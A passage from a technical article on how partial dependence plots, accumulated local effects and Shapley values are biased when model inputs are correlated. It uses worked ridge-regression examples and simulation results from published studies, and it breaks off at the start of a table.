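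The learner determines the value of c, so the slope of the PD for x₁ is not evidence about the effect of x₁ here. A linear regression with a small penalty on the sum of squared coefficients gives c close to 0.5, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. A decision tree that breaks ties in favour of the first column splits only on x₁, so c = 1. If the analyst swapped the two columns and refitted the tree, it would split only on x₂, and the PD for x₁ would be flat.

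Inputs that are nearly copies of each other cause almost the same problem as exact copies, which are rare in real data. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which x₁ and x₂ both equal a shared standard normal quantity plus a little independent noise. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where x₃ is unrelated to the other two. Any model (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃ with α between 0 and 1 predicts this outcome almost perfectly. If the noise in each input has a standard deviation of 0.05, the predictions for α = 0 and α = 1 typically differ by about 0.07, while the outcome has a standard deviation of more than 2. But the PD slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 1 when α = 0, and 2 and 0 when α = 1.

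The mismatch can be even larger in another of their examples, the model (x₁ − x₂)/√δ, where δ is the standard deviation of the noise. At δ = 0.01, the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.14, but the PD for x₁ has a slope of 10. As δ falls towards zero, the predictions approach a constant and the slope grows without limit.

### Formal results on instability

Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove general results about how much Shapley values built from PDs can change when the model changes slightly. The answer depends on how one measures the change in the model. One measure, which can be called the population distance, is the root mean square difference between two models' predictions over the cases that actually occur. Another, the reshuffled distance, also includes artificial cases that take some inputs from one case and the rest from another.

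A small reshuffled distance guarantees similar Shapley values, but a small population distance does not. If reshuffling creates combinations that have zero probability in the population, two models can make the same prediction for every real case and still have different Shapley values. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ both range from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.1. Adding 10 to a model's prediction wherever x₁ is below 0.2 and x₂ is above 0.8 would not change any real prediction, but if a fifth of the cases have x₂ above 0.8, it would raise the PD for x₁ by 2 wherever x₁ is below 0.2.

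Shapley values can be unstable even when every combination of input values is possible. Miroshnikov and colleagues take a range of values for each of two inputs and divide how often the two ranges would occur together if the inputs were independent by how often they actually do. They prove that if this ratio, multiplied by the sum of the two ranges' individual probabilities, has no upper limit across choices of ranges, then an arbitrarily small change in predictions can go with a large change in Shapley values. Jointly normal inputs meet this condition at any nonzero correlation, because when x₂ is extremely large, x₁ is almost never close to zero, although it often would be if the inputs were independent.

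These theorems cover all functions, including ones with isolated spikes that no sensible learner would produce, so the behaviour they show is possible may not be typical. Miroshnikov and colleagues acknowledge that trained models form a much smaller class, so they fitted two boosted-tree models to the same 25,000 rows, one with XGBoost and one with a standard gradient boosting program. The outcome was 3x₂x₃ plus noise, and x₁ was nearly a copy of x₂ with no effect of its own. Both models predicted well, with errors of about 4% and 6% of the size of the outcome. But the XGBoost model's predictions barely depended on x₁, which they attribute to regularisation, while the other model's predictions depended on it heavily.

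The predictions of the two models typically differed by 0.09, but their Shapley values for x₁ and x₂ differed by 0.18 and 0.19. When Miroshnikov and colleagues treated x₁ and x₂ as a single unit, the difference fell to 0.05. The data therefore determined the contribution of the pair quite well, but how it was divided between x₁ and x₂ depended on the learner. Single-input PD curves would have hidden most of this disagreement, because x₃ averages zero in this example and so the effects of x₁ and x₂ cancel out in the average.

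### How different learners fill the gaps

The regions without data are easy to overlook because a combination of inputs can be very rare even when each value is common. Suppose two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9. If the grid for x₁ follows its own distribution, 2.5% of the combinations used for the PD have x₁ above 1 and x₂ below −1, compared with only about one case in 7 million in the population. Restricting the grid to values between the 5th and 95th percentiles of x₁ doesn't remove these combinations, since a value slightly above 1 is well inside those limits.

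A poorly chosen grid can add another problem, even when inputs are independent. Evenly spaced grid points for a skewed input may fall in the wide gaps between outliers, as Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. Placing the points at quantiles avoids this, but it doesn't prevent unlikely combinations of inputs. Molnar and colleagues add that extrapolation is especially likely to mislead when the model relies on interactions.

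#### Trees and forests

In a corner of the input space with no data, a decision tree's leaf stretches from the query point to the nearest data in one direction or another, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates this with 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁ and a noiseless outcome, x₁ + x₂². A tree with about 100 leaves was chosen by cross-validation, which tests each candidate model on data held back from fitting. The tree's PD for x₁ was much too high at small x₁, and its PD for x₂ was too low at small x₂.

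At a point such as (0.2, 0.9), the true value is 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. If the tree isolates this corner with splits on x₂, the point shares a leaf with cases near (0.9, 0.9), so the tree predicts about 1.71. At (0.9, 0.2), the true value is 0.94, but the tree predicts about 0.24, the outcome of cases near (0.2, 0.2). Predictions in these corners therefore depend on x₂ alone, which flattens the PD for x₁ and steepens the PD for x₂. If the tree had used x₁ for the same splits, it would have steepened the PD for x₁ and flattened the PD for x₂, while its predictions for real cases would hardly have changed.

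Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, explain random forest predictions through potential nearest neighbours, the training cases that could share a leaf with a given query point. In a well-covered region, these cases all lie close to the query. In a corner of the input space with no training data, almost any training case can be a potential nearest neighbour, because a long, thin rectangle can connect the corner to many parts of the data without enclosing many cases. The forest's prediction there therefore averages outcomes from cases far from the query.

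They demonstrated this with 200 cases in which the outcome was x₁ plus noise, while x₂ had no effect but a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They repeated the simulation 100 times and averaged the forests. Within the data, the predictions depended almost entirely on x₁, but outside the data they rose with both inputs. A forest usually considers only a random subset of the inputs at each split, so many of its splits use x₂ even when only x₁ matters. If half the trees base their prediction at the corner (0.9, 0.1) on cases with similar x₁ and half on cases with similar x₂, the forest predicts about 0.5 there instead of 0.9. Averaging more trees makes this prediction more stable but does not correct it. As a result, the PD for x₁ is too flat, and the PD for x₂ has a slope when it should have none.

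#### Neural networks

With neural networks, the larger problem is variation between fits. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks with 20 hidden nodes each on the same kind of data. The networks agreed closely where there were data, but the standard deviation of their predictions rose sharply further away. Hooker and Mentch suspect this is similar to how high-degree polynomials swing wildly outside the range of their data.

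Good predictive accuracy does not guarantee a reliable PD curve when inputs are correlated. Apley added noise to the outcome x₁ + x₂² and fitted networks with ten hidden nodes to 50 fresh samples of 200 cases. In cross-validation, the networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance, close to the 97.2% that a perfect model would explain. Their PD curves still varied so much that many were of little use for understanding either input. An analyst normally has only one sample, so would not see this variation.

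PD averages away some of this variation, because errors at different values of x₂ can cancel. Heiß and colleagues prove that, at any value of the selected input, the variance of the PD across fits is at most the average variance of the model's predictions, with the average taken over the marginal distribution of the remaining inputs. This bound can be large even if the fits vary only where there are no data, because the marginal distribution includes those places.

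#### Linear models

A linear model applies the same coefficients everywhere, so it needs no data in the corners if the true function is linear. By the result for sums, the slope of its PD for an input is that input's coefficient. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, estimates the coefficients of a correctly specified linear model without bias at any correlation short of ±1. Correlation only makes the estimates noisier. With two inputs, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99.

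The same holds for other models with the correct functional form. Apley notes that a model β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂² might extrapolate reliably if the true function has that form. Similarly, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) says that importance scores that average over the marginal distribution are reliable when the model can extrapolate, as when the function is known, but can become unreliable when it cannot.

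A rigid formula can mislead as much as a tree if its form is wrong. Suppose the true function is x₁² + x₂, and an analyst fits Apley's formula to data whose inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. With unlimited data, least squares gives 0.9x₁ + 0.81x₂² plus a constant. This fit explains 71% of the variance of the true function, but it shows a straight-line effect for x₁ and a curved one for x₂, the reverse of the truth. If the inputs were uncorrelated, both coefficients would be zero and the failure would be obvious.

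### How a penalty redistributes a shared effect

Besides extrapolation, bias can come from regularisation, which pushes most learners towards simple or small solutions. It makes predictions less sensitive to noise, but when inputs are correlated it can shift estimated effects from one input to another.

Ridge regression shows this in a form simple enough to calculate. It is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. In the version given in *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* (2012), it minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, where λ is the penalty per observation. The solution is

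β̂ = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY/n,

where X holds the inputs, Y holds the outcomes and I is the identity matrix. In a large sample, XᵀX/n approaches the correlation matrix Σ of standardised inputs, and XᵀY/n approaches Σβ, where β holds the true coefficients. The fitted coefficients therefore approach (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ.

The numbers that follow are a worked illustration, not a published result. Let the true function be −0.5x₁ + x₂, the correlation 0.9 and λ = 0.1. Then

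(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σ = [1.1, 0.9; 0.9, 1.1]⁻¹ [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] = [0.725, 0.225; 0.225, 0.725],

with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix. The fitted coefficients are

β̂₁ = 0.725 · (−0.5) + 0.225 · 1 = −0.14,

β̂₂ = 0.225 · (−0.5) + 0.725 · 1 = 0.61.

The partial dependence for x₁ has a slope of −0.14 instead of −0.5. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the same penalty would divide each coefficient by 1.1 and give a slope of −0.45.

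At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ and x₂ mostly move together, so the data contain a lot of information about their combined effect and little about the difference between their effects. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) gives the general rule that the penalty shrinks coefficients more in directions where the data vary less. Here, Σ has a variance of 1.9 in the direction of the sum and 0.1 in the direction of the difference. Ridge regression therefore keeps 1.9/(1.9 + 0.1) = 95% of the sum of the coefficients, which falls from 0.5 to 0.475, but only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 50% of the difference between them, which falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The two coefficients move towards each other, and the smaller one ends up near zero.

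This compromise reduces the sum of squared coefficients from 1.25 to 0.39, and the resulting error in the predictions is only 8% of the variance of the true function. Stronger correlation increases the error in the slope, but not necessarily the error in the predictions, as the table shows for the same true function and penalty.

| Correlation | PD slope for x₁ (true value −0.5) | PD slope for x₂ (true value 1) | Prediction error, as share of the variance of f |
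|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 | 0.91 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | −0.39 | 0.86 | 2.2% |
| 0.9 | −0.14 | 0.61 | 8.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 3.8% |

At a correlation of 0.99, the partial dependence for x₁ slopes in the wrong direction. A larger penalty also reverses the slope at a correlation of 0.9, once λ exceeds about 0.24.

The size of the bias also depends on the true coefficients. If both were 1, the fitted ones would both be 0.95 at a correlation of 0.9 and λ = 0.1, because there would be no difference between them to shrink. If they were 1 and 0, the fitted ones would be 0.725 and 0.225, so an input with no effect would get a sizeable slope. The bias tends to be worst when the coefficients have opposite signs, as in the example, and the effects partly cancel in the data.

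Not every form of regularisation evens out the coefficients. A penalty on their absolute values often drops one of two similar inputs. In the experiment by Miroshnikov and colleagues, XGBoost put nearly the whole effect on x₂, which happened to be correct. With the same settings, it treated x₁ and x₂ about equally when no noise distinguished them. An analyst who knows only that a model is regularised therefore cannot tell which way its PD is biased.

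### What more data can fix

Extrapolation error depends on where the analyst evaluates the model, so measuring effects only near real cases can separate it from regularisation bias, which depends on how the fit divides a shared effect. Accumulated local effects (ALE) do this by adding up small changes in prediction, each averaged over cases close to the value in question. In Apley's simulations, the ALE curves of the same trees and networks were close to the truth, so most of the error in their PDs came from extrapolation. For the ridge model, the ALE curve for x₁ would have a slope of −0.14, the same as the PD, because the model has that slope everywhere.

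In practice, the mechanisms often compound each other. The ridge model's predictions are typically off by 0.17 for real cases, but would typically be off by 0.53 if x₁ and x₂ came from different cases, as they do in a PD calculation. The error is smaller for real cases because x₁ and x₂ move together, so the excess effect given to x₁ mostly makes up for the effect taken from x₂.

More data reduce extrapolation error only if the missing combinations can occur, and even then progress may be very slow. At a correlation of 0.9, a sample of 100,000 would most likely contain no case with x₁ above 1 and x₂ below −1. Hooker and Mentch studied how sample size affects importance scores computed by shuffling one input's values, which creates the same unlikely combinations as PD. With samples of 100 to 5,000, the scores for forests and networks overstated the importance of two correlated inputs. This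 distortion disappeared in the larger samples when the correlation was weak, but only shrank when it was strong.

Bias can remain even with very large samples. In *Model Interpretation*, Liu and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 rows with correlations of about 0.985 in absolute value. In one test, the outcome included an interaction between x₂ and x₄, while x₅ was related to the outcome only through its correlation with x₃. The network explained 98.8% of the variance, against a theoretical maximum of 98.9%. The true PDs for x₄ and x₅ were both flat, but the estimated curves were clearly not. In another test, where the true function was a sum of single-input terms and the correlations were about as strong, the PDs were close to the ALE curves. Extrapolation can therefore cause error, by an amount that depends on the function and the fit.

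More data reduces regularisation bias only if the penalty per observation, λ, falls. With λ fixed at 0.1, the slope in the ridge example stays near −0.14 however large the sample gets. If the total penalty stays at 100, λ is 0.1 with 1,000 cases, 0.01 with 10,000 and 0.001 with 100,000, and the slope goes from −0.14 to −0.43 to −0.49.

The penalty can still be worthwhile in a small sample. With 20 cases and noise of standard deviation 1, the slope for x₁ has a typical error of 0.51 without a penalty and 0.45 with λ = 0.1, because the penalty removes more variance than it adds bias. With 200 cases, the typical error is 0.16 without the penalty and 0.37 with it. Analysts usually choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data, and the chosen penalty tends to fall as the sample grows. But the accuracy of predictions for real cases depends only weakly on how the model divides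 an effect between inputs that are nearly copies of each other.

Data in which the inputs vary more independently can improve estimates more than additional rows of the same kind. Miroshnikov and colleagues trained XGBoost on five datasets of 25,000 rows that differed only in how much independent noise x₁ and x₂ contained. All five models had prediction errors between 4% and 5% of the size of the outcome. With no noise, the Shapley values for x₁ were typically off by 0.67, about half the size of the outcome. With the most noise, which was still small, they were typically off by 0.07.

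## How large the bias is in simulations

Nobody knows the true partial dependence (PD) on real data, so researchers measure the error of PD estimates in simulations, where they choose the function that generates the outcomes. In one simulation by Heiß and colleagues, two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. The true PD for one of them was a straight line with a slope of 1, and that input had a standard deviation of 1. A boosted-tree model tuned for accurate prediction gave a PD for this input that was typically off by 0.55.

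### Four sources of error

An estimated PD depends on two random samples, one that trains the model and one that supplies the rows for the average. Let E_F be the average over the models that a learner would produce from fresh training samples, and E_D the average over fresh sets of n rows used to compute the PD of a given model. Let est(a) be the estimated PD at a value a of the selected input. Its mean squared error around the true PD is then

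(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

| Component | Formula | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | E_F[PD_f̂(a)] − PD_f(a) | The models a learner produces have, on average, a different PD from f |
| Estimation bias | E_F[E_D[est(a)] − PD_f̂(a)] | The rows in the average also shaped the model |
| Model variance | Var_F(E_D[est(a)]) | Different training samples give different models |
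| Estimation variance | E_F[Var_D(est(a))] | n rows stand in for the whole distribution |

Estimation bias is zero if the learner has not seen the rows, and estimation variance, which comes from the spread of the ICE curves, shrinks as n grows. Neither has much to do with correlation. Model bias does, and rewriting it shows why. PD_f̂(a) is an average over the remaining inputs X_C, and the order of two averages does not matter, so

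model bias = E over X_C of (E_F[f̂(a, X_C)] − f(a, X_C)).

The term in brackets is the learner's bias at one combination of inputs, and the outer average includes values of X_C that never occur with x_S = a.

When two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the range of x₂ that contains 95% of the cases with x₁ = 2 contains only 17% of the marginal distribution of x₂. Suppose a model is unbiased inside that range and predicts 0.5 too low outside it. Its predictions for real cases with x₁ = 2 would be almost unbiased, but its PD at x₁ = 2 would be 0.42 too low. At x₁ = 0, the corresponding range contains 61% of the marginal distribution, so the same error would make the PD 0.20 too low.

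### A test with a correlation of 0.9

Heiß and colleagues used the function

f = x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂,

with four standard normal inputs. x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, while x₃ and x₄ were independent of everything and had no effect. The standard deviation of the noise was a fifth of that of the outcome. They drew samples of 1,250 and 10,000 cases, 30 times each, and fitted two kinds of model. One was XGBoost. The other was an additive spline model, which adds up smooth curves for single inputs and smooth surfaces for pairs, and can therefore represent f. They fitted each in a tuned version, with settings chosen for accurate predictions on separate data, and in an overfitted version, with settings picked by hand to follow the training data too closely.

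Heiß and colleagues then computed PD and ALE curves at 100 quantiles of each input, centred them, and averaged the squared errors along each curve. They compared PD estimates with the true PD curve and ALE estimates with the true ALE curve, because the two true curves differ when f contains an interaction, as it does here. For x₁, the centred PD of f is x₁ and its ALE curve is x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1). Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, point out that for an additive function PD and ALE have the same true curve however dependent the inputs are.

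The table gives the mean squared errors of curves computed on validation rows, the fifth of each sample held out from training. A few entries were calculated from the published bias and variance.

| Model and input | PD, 1,250 cases | PD, 10,000 cases | ALE, 1,250 cases | ALE, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, tuned, x₁ | 0.301 | 0.180 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| XGBoost, tuned, x₂ | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.039 | 0.005 |
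| XGBoost, overfitted, x₁ | 0.188 | 0.103 | 0.524 | 0.065 |
| XGBoost, overfitted, x₂ | 0.389 | 0.270 | 0.602 | 0.078 |
| Splines, overfitted, x₁ | 0.093 | 0.225 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Splines, overfitted, x₂ | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.030 | 0.002 |

The tuned spline model had low PD and ALE errors. Its PD errors were about 0.009 for each input with 1,250 cases and 0.002 with 10,000. Its ALE error was 0.015 for x₁ in the smaller sample and 0.0005 for x₂ in the larger one.

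For tuned XGBoost, almost all of the PD error is bias. Of the 0.301 for x₁, squared bias accounts for 0.289, model variance for about 0.012 and estimation variance for 0.0004. For scale, a straight line with a slope of roughly 0.45 instead of the true slope of 1 would have the same error, though an average along the curve does not show the shape of the error. With eight times as much data, the variance fell by two thirds, but the typical bias fell only from 0.54 to 0.42. The ALE error of the same models fell by almost 90%.

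The estimation variance also suggests that tuned XGBoost went wrong by learning little of the interaction. If the fitted model were f itself, the variance of its centred PD for x₁ would be about 0.004 with 250 validation rows, because the interaction gives each row's ICE curve a different slope. The variance for tuned XGBoost was a tenth of that, so its ICE curves must have differed from one another much less than the true ones. The model could still predict well by bending the curves for the single inputs, as backfitting did for x₁x₂.

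The overfitted XGBoost models predicted new cases less accurately than the tuned ones, but their PD for x₁ had a smaller error at both sample sizes. With 1,250 cases, the typical bias was 0.32 for the overfitted models and 0.54 for the tuned ones. Tuning takes only errors on real cases into account. For x₂, the tuned models had the smaller PD error, so overfitting does not reliably reduce that error.

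The overfitted splines failed differently, because their PDs varied too much between samples. With 10,000 cases, their PD for x₁ had an error more than 100 times that of their ALE curve. Nearly all of that error was variance, and the typical bias was only 0.06. These models could represent f and followed it closely where there were data, but their penalty was too weak to stop them from swinging up or down elsewhere, differently in each sample. Their PD error was even larger with 10,000 cases than with 1,250, though not purely because of sample size, since Heiß and colleagues picked new settings for each size. For a PD to be reliable, the learner must therefore be able to represent the true function and also recover it outside the data, as the tuned splines did.

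Heiß and colleagues did not rerun this function with the correlation removed, so the evidence that correlation caused the errors comes from comparisons within and between their tests. In the same tuned XGBoost models, the PD error for the unrelated input x₃ was only 0.002. They also ran two tests with independent inputs, where PD and ALE have the same true curve. One used the standard test function with the term 10 sin(πx₁x₂), and the other used a physics formula for the interference of two waves. The results for x₁, again for tuned XGBoost and validation rows, were as follows.

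| Function with independent inputs | PD, 1,250 cases | PD, 10,000 cases | ALE, 1,250 cases | ALE, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine test function | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.141 | 0.017 |
| Wave interference | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.104 | 0.015 |

When the inputs were independent, PD was more accurate than ALE by a factor of two to three. Even in the smaller sample, PD's error on the sine function was under 1% of the variance of the true curve, compared with about 30% for x₁ in the correlated test.

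### Training, validation and cross-validated estimates

Heiß and colleagues compared three ways of using the same n cases. In the first, they trained the model on all the cases and computed the curve on those same cases. In the second, they trained on 80% and computed the curve on the other 20%. In the third, five-fold cross-validation, they repeated the 80/20 split five times, holding out a different fifth each time, and averaged the five curves.

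Computing the PD of the tuned XGBoost models on training rows, on validation rows or with cross-validation made little difference. With 1,250 cases, the error for x₁ was 0.281, 0.301 and 0.295, respectively. With 10,000 cases, the typical bias was 0.41, 0.42 and 0.42. Using training rows added no noticeable bias, even in overfitted models. All three methods average over the marginal distribution, so none reduces the model bias.

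Cross-validation helped when models varied a lot from one training sample to the next. For overfitted XGBoost with 1,250 cases, the variance of the PD for x₂ was 0.13 with cross-validation, compared with 0.24 on validation rows. This was mainly because averaging five models evens out some of their differences.

ALE was far more sensitive to the number of rows. For tuned XGBoost and 1,250 cases, its error for x₁ was 0.016 on training rows, 0.032 with cross-validation and 0.047 on validation rows. With 250 validation rows and about 100 intervals, each interval holds two or three rows on average, and about 8% hold none by chance, which biases the curve. The shortage of rows also explains the worst ALE results in the first table. For overfitted XGBoost and x₁, the total variance was 0.10 on training rows and 0.53 on validation rows, and 0.49 of the latter came from having too few rows.

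To isolate this effect, Heiß and colleagues applied both methods to the true functions, using between 10 and 1,000,000 rows. The PD error shrank with the number of rows as the theory predicts. For inputs without interactions, the ALE error dropped sharply once there were as many rows as intervals. An analyst with a small dataset is therefore better off computing ALE on the training rows than setting aside a small validation set.

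### Earlier simulations with ten inputs

Hooker and Mentch had already looked at PD and ICE curves under strong correlation in 2019, in work they later published with Zhou under a different title. Their main design had ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise,

with a noise standard deviation of only 0.1. All the inputs were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. They fitted random forests and neural networks with 20 hidden nodes to 50 simulated datasets and averaged the curves, because they were mainly interested in bias. The ICE curves belonged to 11 fixed reference cases in which x₁ equalled x₂, so each case started from a combination that was common in the data.

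The true PD for x₁ is a straight line with a slope of 1. A forest flattens this line near both ends even when the inputs are independent, because a leaf at the edge averages over cases further in. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests' PD was, if anything, less flattened than with independent inputs. Hooker and Mentch explain that the two correlated inputs together carry a strong signal, so the forests split more often on at least one of them, which reduces the error at the edges.

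The ten-input design is an easy case because x₁ and x₂ have equal coefficients. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, the two inputs together should contribute 1.0. Trees that rely on cases with similar x₁ predict a contribution of about 1.8, and trees that rely on cases with similar x₂ predict about 0.2. If the forest contains equal numbers of both, the errors cancel and the average is right. They do not cancel in the two-input example, where the coefficients are 1 and 0 and the forest gave a slope to the input that had no effect. A simulation in which the correlated inputs have similar effects can therefore make PD look safer than it is.

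The neural networks' PD for x₁ varied more between datasets at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0. The ICE curves differed considerably from the true lines even after averaging over 50 datasets, and the curve from a single dataset would usually be further off. In the two-input example, the ICE curves of both learners were wrong mainly where there were no similar cases.

Both studies have only one correlated pair of inputs, so they do not show whether the errors add up or cancel when an input is correlated with dozens of others, as is common in medical or economic records. Heiß and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few inputs and two classes of model. They also leave open what happens when the rows used for the curve come from a different population than the training data, for example when a hospital applies a purchased model to its own patients.

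Tests on real data can't measure this bias directly because there is no known true curve to compare with. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) derives limits on how much PD and ALE curves can change when someone perturbs the data or the model, and includes experiments on real datasets. Such tests can show that a curve is unstable, but a stable curve may still be wrong. For example, the PD curves of the tuned XGBoost models were wrong even though they varied little from sample to sample.

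### Confidence bands

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, use their refitting method to put a confidence band around a PD. They fit the model m times on resampled versions of the data, compute the PD of each fit on the cases left out, and average the m curves. At a value a, they estimate the variance of this average as

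(1/m + c) · Σ(PD_d(a) − mean)² / (m − 1),

summing over the fits d = 1, …, m. The 95% band extends about two standard errors to either side of the average curve, with the exact multiple taken from the t-distribution.

If every refit used fresh data, c would be zero. With only one dataset, the refits share many of their cases, so their results are too similar and the usual formula understates the variance. Molnar and colleagues therefore set c to the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases, a rough correction that Nadeau and Bengio devised for estimates of prediction error. When each refit trains on 63.2% of the data, c is 0.58. With 15 refits, the correction makes the band about three times as wide.

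The simulations covered linear models, trees and forests, fitted to a linear and a nonlinear function with independent inputs, with 10,000 repetitions of each experiment. Nominal 95% bands contained their target only 33% to 59% of the time without the correction, and 80% to 98% of the time with it. Resampling with replacement generally brought coverage closer to 95% than resampling without. Between 10 and 20 refits worked best, because further refits narrowed the bands without adding information.

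Some models provide their own variance estimates, so they don't need to be refitted. *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) uses these estimates to study how a learning algorithm's settings affect its performance. The data come from an automatic search that tries many settings in promising regions and few elsewhere. Moosbauer and colleagues hypothesised that this uneven sampling would bias the model and make its PD misleading. They computed uncertainty bands from a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions come with uncertainty estimates that are typically larger far from the data. This is useful where the PD relies on extrapolation, but the bands leave out the error from averaging over a finite number of rows. When Molnar and colleagues tested this approach on a linear function with independent inputs, bands meant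 to have 95% coverage had 66% to 71% for a Gaussian process and about 35% for a linear model. Bands from 15 refits had 95% to 97% coverage.

In a later study of the same bands, *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) drew normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, deleted up to 40% of the values in some inputs and filled the gaps by several methods. Filling each gap once generally gave poor coverage, because it treats a guess as an observation. Multiple imputation, which fills the gaps many times and adds the variation between the versions to the variance, kept the coverage of the PD bands close to that for complete data. Golchian and Wright report very little bias in PD with every method, but they measure it against the average PD of the same learner trained on complete data, not against the true PD.

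The coverage figures for refitted models in Molnar and colleagues' main experiments measure how often the confidence band contains the learner's average PD. The band contains the true PD equally often only if the learner is unbiased, including at combinations of feature values without data. The results of Heiß and colleagues for tuned XGBoost and x₁ show how far the learner's average PD can be from the true PD. With 1,250 cases, the PD had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across samples, so a 95% band would extend about 0.22 to either side of the estimate, but the typical bias was 0.54. With 10,000 cases, the band would extend only 0.13 to either side, and the typical bias was still 0.42. The larger sample narrows the band faster than it reduces the bias, so the band becomes less likely to contain the true curve.

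## Averages that respect the correlation between inputs

Every version of partial dependence (PD) includes predictions for input combinations that rarely occur, so refitting the model or changing the rows used in the average does not remove the bias. Several other methods average only over values of the remaining inputs that occur at or near the given value of the selected input. They need less extrapolation, but not all of them return the component f_S.

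### The conditional average

The simplest of these methods uses only the cases that have the given value of the selected input. The result is the conditional average that Friedman rejected:

M(a) = E[f̂(a, X_C) | X_S = a].

The graph of this average is often called an M-plot, short for marginal plot, which is confusing because the average uses the conditional distribution. To estimate the average at x_S = a, an analyst averages the model's predictions for the rows whose x_S lies in a small window around a. These rows are all real cases, so the average includes no impossible combinations of inputs.

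The drawback is that the curve also contains the effects of correlated inputs. Let f̂ = −0.5x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.9. Among cases with x₁ = a, the mean of x₂ is 0.9a, so

M(a) = −0.5a + 0.9a = 0.4a.

The slope is +0.4, although raising x₁ by 1 lowers every prediction by 0.5, because cases with a higher x₁ also tend to have a higher x₂, and the effect of x₂ outweighs that of x₁. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias when it arises from regressing the outcome on x₁ alone. The two are closely related because, as Liu and colleagues show, if the model predicts the mean outcome correctly, the conditional average is the mean of y given x₁, which an analyst could estimate without fitting a model to the other inputs.

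Liu and colleagues also split the conditional average into an effect of the selected input and a "cross effect" for each remaining input. The cross effect is the model's slope in the remaining input times the rate at which that input's mean changes with x_S. In the example, the selected input's own effect has a slope of −0.5 and the cross effect 1 · 0.9 = 0.9. To recover the component, a method has to keep the −0.5 and drop the 0.9.

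### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) in 2016 and published a fuller account with Jingyu Zhu in 2020. ALE averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The computation for a single input is as follows.

1. Divide the range of the selected input into K intervals with edges z₀ < z₁ < … < z_K, usually at quantiles so that each interval holds about the same number of rows.
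2. For each row in interval k, predict twice, once with the selected input set to the upper edge z_k and once with it set to the lower edge z_(k−1). Leave the remaining inputs alone and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences over the rows in the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one in question.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

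Before the last step, the curve at the edge z_k is

g(z_k) = Σ (1/n_j) Σ [f̂(z_j, x_C,i) − f̂(z_(j−1), x_C,i)],

where the outer sum runs over the intervals j = 1, …, k and the inner sum over the n_j rows i in interval j. If the model is smooth and the intervals shrink, g becomes the integral of E[∂f̂/∂x_S | X_S = z] over z. Liu and colleagues show that PD, apart from a constant, is the same integral with the slope averaged over the marginal distribution. The two methods therefore differ only in which cases they use to average the slope at each value. The version with differences also works for trees, whose predictions jump at thresholds and have a slope of zero everywhere else.

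Subtracting two predictions for the same row removes the effect of the correlated inputs, because those inputs have the same values in both. To prove it for an additive function, let f̂ = f_S(x_S) + f_C(x_C). For any row i in interval j,

f̂(z_j, x_C,i) − f̂(z_(j−1), x_C,i) = f_S(z_j) + f_C(x_C,i) − f_S(z_(j−1)) − f_C(x_C,i) = f_S(z_j) − f_S(z_(j−1)).

Every row in the interval gives the same difference, so the average equals it too. When the differences are added up, all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

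g(z_k) = f_S(z_k) − f_S(z₀).

This is the component minus a constant. The result holds for any joint distribution, as long as every interval contains a row. In the linear example, ALE gives the correct slope of −0.5.

The proof for PD assumes that the sum holds at every combination of inputs in the average, including those in regions without data, whereas for ALE it only has to hold near the data. The model's slopes must still be accurate near the data, and strong correlation can make them hard to estimate. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, both the ALE and PD curves depend on how the learner divides their shared effect.

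### The four-row example again

The fitted model f̂ = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and the rows (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) show how the three averages differ. With interval edges at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the lowest row counted in the first interval, the differences for x₁ are:

| Interval | Rows | Differences | Average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
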